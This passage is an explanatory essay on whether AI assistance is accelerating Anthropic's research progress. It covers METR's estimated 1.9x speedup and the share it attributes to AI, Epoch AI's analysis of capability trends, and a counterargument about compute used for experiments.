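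By the autumn, the evidence pointed more towards AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, found that scores on the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

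METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, a multiplier of about 1.7×. Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's rule give a similar 1.8×, but both figures are uncertain enough that the match could be a coincidence. But in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice the measured acceleration.

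These findings also weaken the conclusion of Anthropic's August report that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy containing that threshold at Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much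 AI was speeding up research.

Progress has also accelerated for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

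They arrived in 2024, when Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so AI assistance probably didn't cause that change. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and to let models spend more computing power on each answer. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools.

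In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its index, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year, five points is a little over four months of progress. One score is weak evidence of a new trend because the index has a wide margin of error. For example, Epoch AI's table of records lists a range of about 130 to 139 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later, which makes a fluke less likely.

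### Why the trend can't identify its cause

A capability score reflects everything that went into the model, including chips, staff, data, new ideas and AI assistance. Suppose a laboratory's scores used to rise by 14 points a year and now rise by 28. The same increase could occur if the laboratory gave its researchers better agents, or if they found one good training method without AI assistance and applied it to several models in a row.

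A straight line can mislead just as easily. If easy improvements are running out, AI may be what keeps progress at its old pace.

METR tried to rule out causes other than AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling caused by AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement based on this evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

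Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the compute researchers use to test ideas matters as well as training compute. A laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Under Greenblatt's rule, if labour and compute for experiments both grew 1.9-fold, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, and the added compute would account for 45% of the gain on a multiplicative scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half.

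That conclusion depends on how one divides the credit between AI and the extra chips. If Anthropic assigned more chips to experiments only because agents had made those experiments worth running, the extra chips are partly an effect of AI. A regulator deciding whether to restrict chips for research would want to count the extra chips separately, as Tadepalli does. Someone asking how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI would include them in AI's share.
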